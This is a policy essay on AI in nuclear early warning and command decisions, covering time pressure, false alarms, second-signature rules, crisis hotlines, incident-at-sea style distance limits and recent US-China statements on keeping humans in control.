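In the optimistic case, software processes satellite, radar and other data faster than people can, which the Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration* says could give decision-makers more time. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025) adds that more accurate warning could reduce both false alarms and missed attacks. A leader who trusts the sensors to catch a real attack has less reason to act on a doubtful warning.

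Amoroso and colleagues call the hope of gaining time an illusion in nuclear early warning, mainly because people would spend the saved minutes checking the software. They point to research in which small, deliberate changes to an image cause software to make errors that no person would make. An enemy could exploit such weaknesses, and they could also cause errors by chance. Scholars also disagree about whether an honest mistake can legally excuse a state that uses force against an attack that never happened.

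The argument is weaker when officers would have run the same checks anyway, as in the false alarms of 1979 and 1980. Software that raised the alarm two minutes earlier would have let them start checking that much sooner. Checking takes longest when the software infers an attack from patterns that no separate sensor can confirm.

Jack Shanahan, the first director of the Pentagon's joint AI centre, warned that combining data from different sources "may create false confidence" in the information leaders receive, according to the Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War*. If one program merges satellite and radar reports into a single picture, officers would still get information quickly, but they may no longer be able to test one report against the other, which was their quickest check. A government can avoid this by giving officers the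 raw readings as well.

Militaries can also use the time that software saves to speed up operations. Amoroso and colleagues distinguish time pressure that comes from the situation, such as a missile's flight time, from time pressure that commanders impose. Their example of the second is Gaza, where a source told +972 Magazine that software had helped increase the number of targets identified from 50 a year to 100 a day. Another source said superiors judged staff by the number of targets they produced. The time saved went into finding more targets, but a government could instead have kept the number fixed and examined each target more closely.

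AI probably adds the most time when it helps analysts notice preparations for an attack days or weeks ahead, because people can then check its conclusions without hurrying. For now, the dispute is largely about future systems. Scharre and Depp (2026), in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, report that the Pentagon is concentrating on AI for planning, intelligence and office work, and giving nuclear operations lower priority.

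### A second signature

An American president can order a nuclear strike without anyone else's consent. Two-person rules bind the crews who carry out the order, but not the president. In 2018 the scholars Richard Betts and Matthew Waxman proposed that, before any nuclear first use, the defence secretary should certify that the order was genuine and the attorney general should certify that it was legal. Certification would take minutes if both officials could be reached, and would give each a chance to object.

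A second person may have prevented the use of a nuclear torpedo in October 1962, when American crews were trying to force a Soviet submarine to the surface. Accounts differ on how close the submarine's captain came to using it, but by some, he wanted to and was talked out of it by Vasili Arkhipov, a senior officer who happened to be on board. But if the president chooses a second official for loyalty, that official might simply agree.

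Requiring consent from Congress would cause a much longer delay. Since 2016, Representative Ted Lieu and Senator Ed Markey have repeatedly introduced a bill that would bar the president from using nuclear weapons first unless Congress had declared war and expressly authorized the strike. Critics say this would weaken the American promise to defend allies, since an enemy army might win before Congress voted. In most other cases the delay would do little harm, because a country planning to strike first can largely choose when to do it.

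The bill would not protect against a false alarm, though. It stops applying once the president determines that an enemy has launched a nuclear attack, and a president who believed a faulty warning would conclude that one had. The Senate's draft ban on AI-initiated launches wouldn't help either. A rule for false alarms would have to set a standard of evidence, for example by forbidding a launch until two independent sources, which American procedures already call for, agree that an attack is under way.

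### Hotlines, notice and distance

During the Cuban missile crisis, one of Khrushchev's letters took nearly twelve hours to reach Kennedy in readable form. The two governments set up a direct teletype link the next year. In June 1967, after Israeli forces attacked the American ship *Liberty* off Egypt, President Johnson used the link to tell Moscow that the American aircraft heading towards the area were only going to help the ship. Soviet commanders could otherwise have mistaken the flights for American intervention in the war.

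A hotline works only if someone answers. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from the American defence secretary. Beijing has sometimes used silence to show displeasure, and more reliable equipment wouldn't change that.

After a summit in Washington in September 2026, the two governments agreed to create a channel for AI-related incidents, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). Xinhua's *Chinese, U.S. militaries agree to strengthen crisis communication, prevention* (2026) reported that they would also sign a memorandum on military crisis communication "as soon as possible". Officials discussed further channels on November 2 and 3, according to Newsroom America's *U.S., China Hold Annual Crisis Communications Talks in Washington* (2026). But in mid-November, disagreements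 within the American administration were slowing the memorandum, according to a South China Morning Post report summarised in Tserkovny's Russian-language *The US and China Prepare a Memorandum to Prevent Military Incidents* (2026).

The News International's *US, Chinese security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for military AI* (2026) describes a case such a channel would have to handle. An AI system interferes with a nuclear command network, and the government under attack has only minutes to work out whether another government is responsible. It can call and ask, but whether it believes a denial depends on what proof the other government can offer, such as switching the system off while both sides watch for the interference to stop.

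Advance notice of a launch can prevent an alarm. Under a 1988 agreement, Washington and Moscow tell each other at least 24 hours before they test a long-range missile. Norway had also told Russia about the research rocket that alarmed Russian radar crews in 1995, but the message never reached the crews. Sharing live warning data would go further. In 2000 Clinton and Vladimir Putin agreed to open a joint centre in Moscow for that purpose, but it never opened.

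The best model for keeping autonomous forces apart is the US-Soviet agreement of 1972 on incidents at sea. It barred simulated attacks on each other's ships, and the two navies met every year to go through complaints. Dangerous encounters became rarer. A version for uncrewed boats could set a minimum distance:

> time to react = distance between the boats ÷ closing speed

Two boats heading toward each other at 40 knots each close a gap of 10 nautical miles in seven and a half minutes, and a gap of 40 in half an hour. The rule would add little warning time against missiles, which cross either distance much faster, so the governments would also have to restrict automatic return fire.

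Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) argues that the risk of such an agreement becoming outdated as AI improves is often overstated, because armed forces absorb new technology slowly. A minimum distance is also less likely to become outdated than most rules, since it applies regardless of what software the boats run.

### What Biden and Xi agreed, and what followed

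On November 16, 2024, in Lima, President Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said in the White House's *On the Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024) that the two countries had never made this statement before. Scharre and Depp call the statement a valuable first step.

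The statement adds a person to the decision but does not give that person more time. A president with six minutes to respond to a machine's warning would still comply fully with the statement. The statement is also narrower than the American nuclear policy of 2022, which promised a human in the loop for actions critical to informing the president's decision as well as carrying it out. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that no government is likely to delegate a launch to a machine, and that the greater danger is that AI encourages arms racing, miscalculation and haste among people.

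Neither country can verify the other's compliance, as the Federation of American Scientists points out. Inspectors can count missiles, but they can't easily tell whether an officer thinks about a recommendation or just passes it on. The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) calls for agreements that turn the principle into operational safeguards. Regular, independently audited reports on the AI tools used in nuclear operations would be a start, though governments will be reluctant to let outsiders examine their command systems.

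Trump and Xi reached a broader understanding when they met in Shenzhen in November 2026. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that both sides agreed "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This covers conventional war too. But "involved" is weaker than "control", nobody has defined a major operation, and the public knows the terms mainly from a television interview. Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the understanding will work.

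At the same summit, Trump, Xi and Putin promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. The text, in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), doesn't mention AI. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reported that the leaders set no timetable and that Putin said the declaration would not force anyone to comply. Even so, the declaration is the only nuclear commitment the three have made together since New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, expired in February.

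### The case against slack

An enemy that knows a president can't respond for an hour can use that hour to attack. This is a serious objection for Country B, and requiring a delay before vulnerable missiles can be launched could make war more likely. A government should therefore make its forces survivable before it slows its decisions. It can also exempt immediate self-defence, so that a ship's crew can respond to an incoming missile without waiting for a lawyer.

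A rival may also exploit restraint that it doesn't share. If one navy kept its uncrewed boats 40 miles back and the other did not, the first would give up the water between them. Distance limits therefore need both sides to agree. A state can act alone in hiding its submarines or requiring a second signature, because these steps leave a rival little to exploit. Lowering alert levels falls between these cases. Bush lowered them alone in 1991 and Gorbachev followed, but relations were improving quickly, and it would be rash to expect the same from Beijing or Moscow now.

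Leaders under pressure may waive a delay just when it matters, much as British prime ministers have ordered military action without a Commons vote. Physical delays are harder to waive than procedural ones, since no order can instantly return a warhead from a depot. A law could give the power to waive procedural delays to someone other than the official who wants to hurry, and require a written reason.

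Leaders may waste the extra time or use it to prepare for war, as some did in July 1914. A pause is more likely to help if it lasts until a specific event, such as a report from a second sensor or an answer to a telephone call to the other government, rather than for a fixed number of minutes. Someone should also have the job of arguing that the alarm is false.
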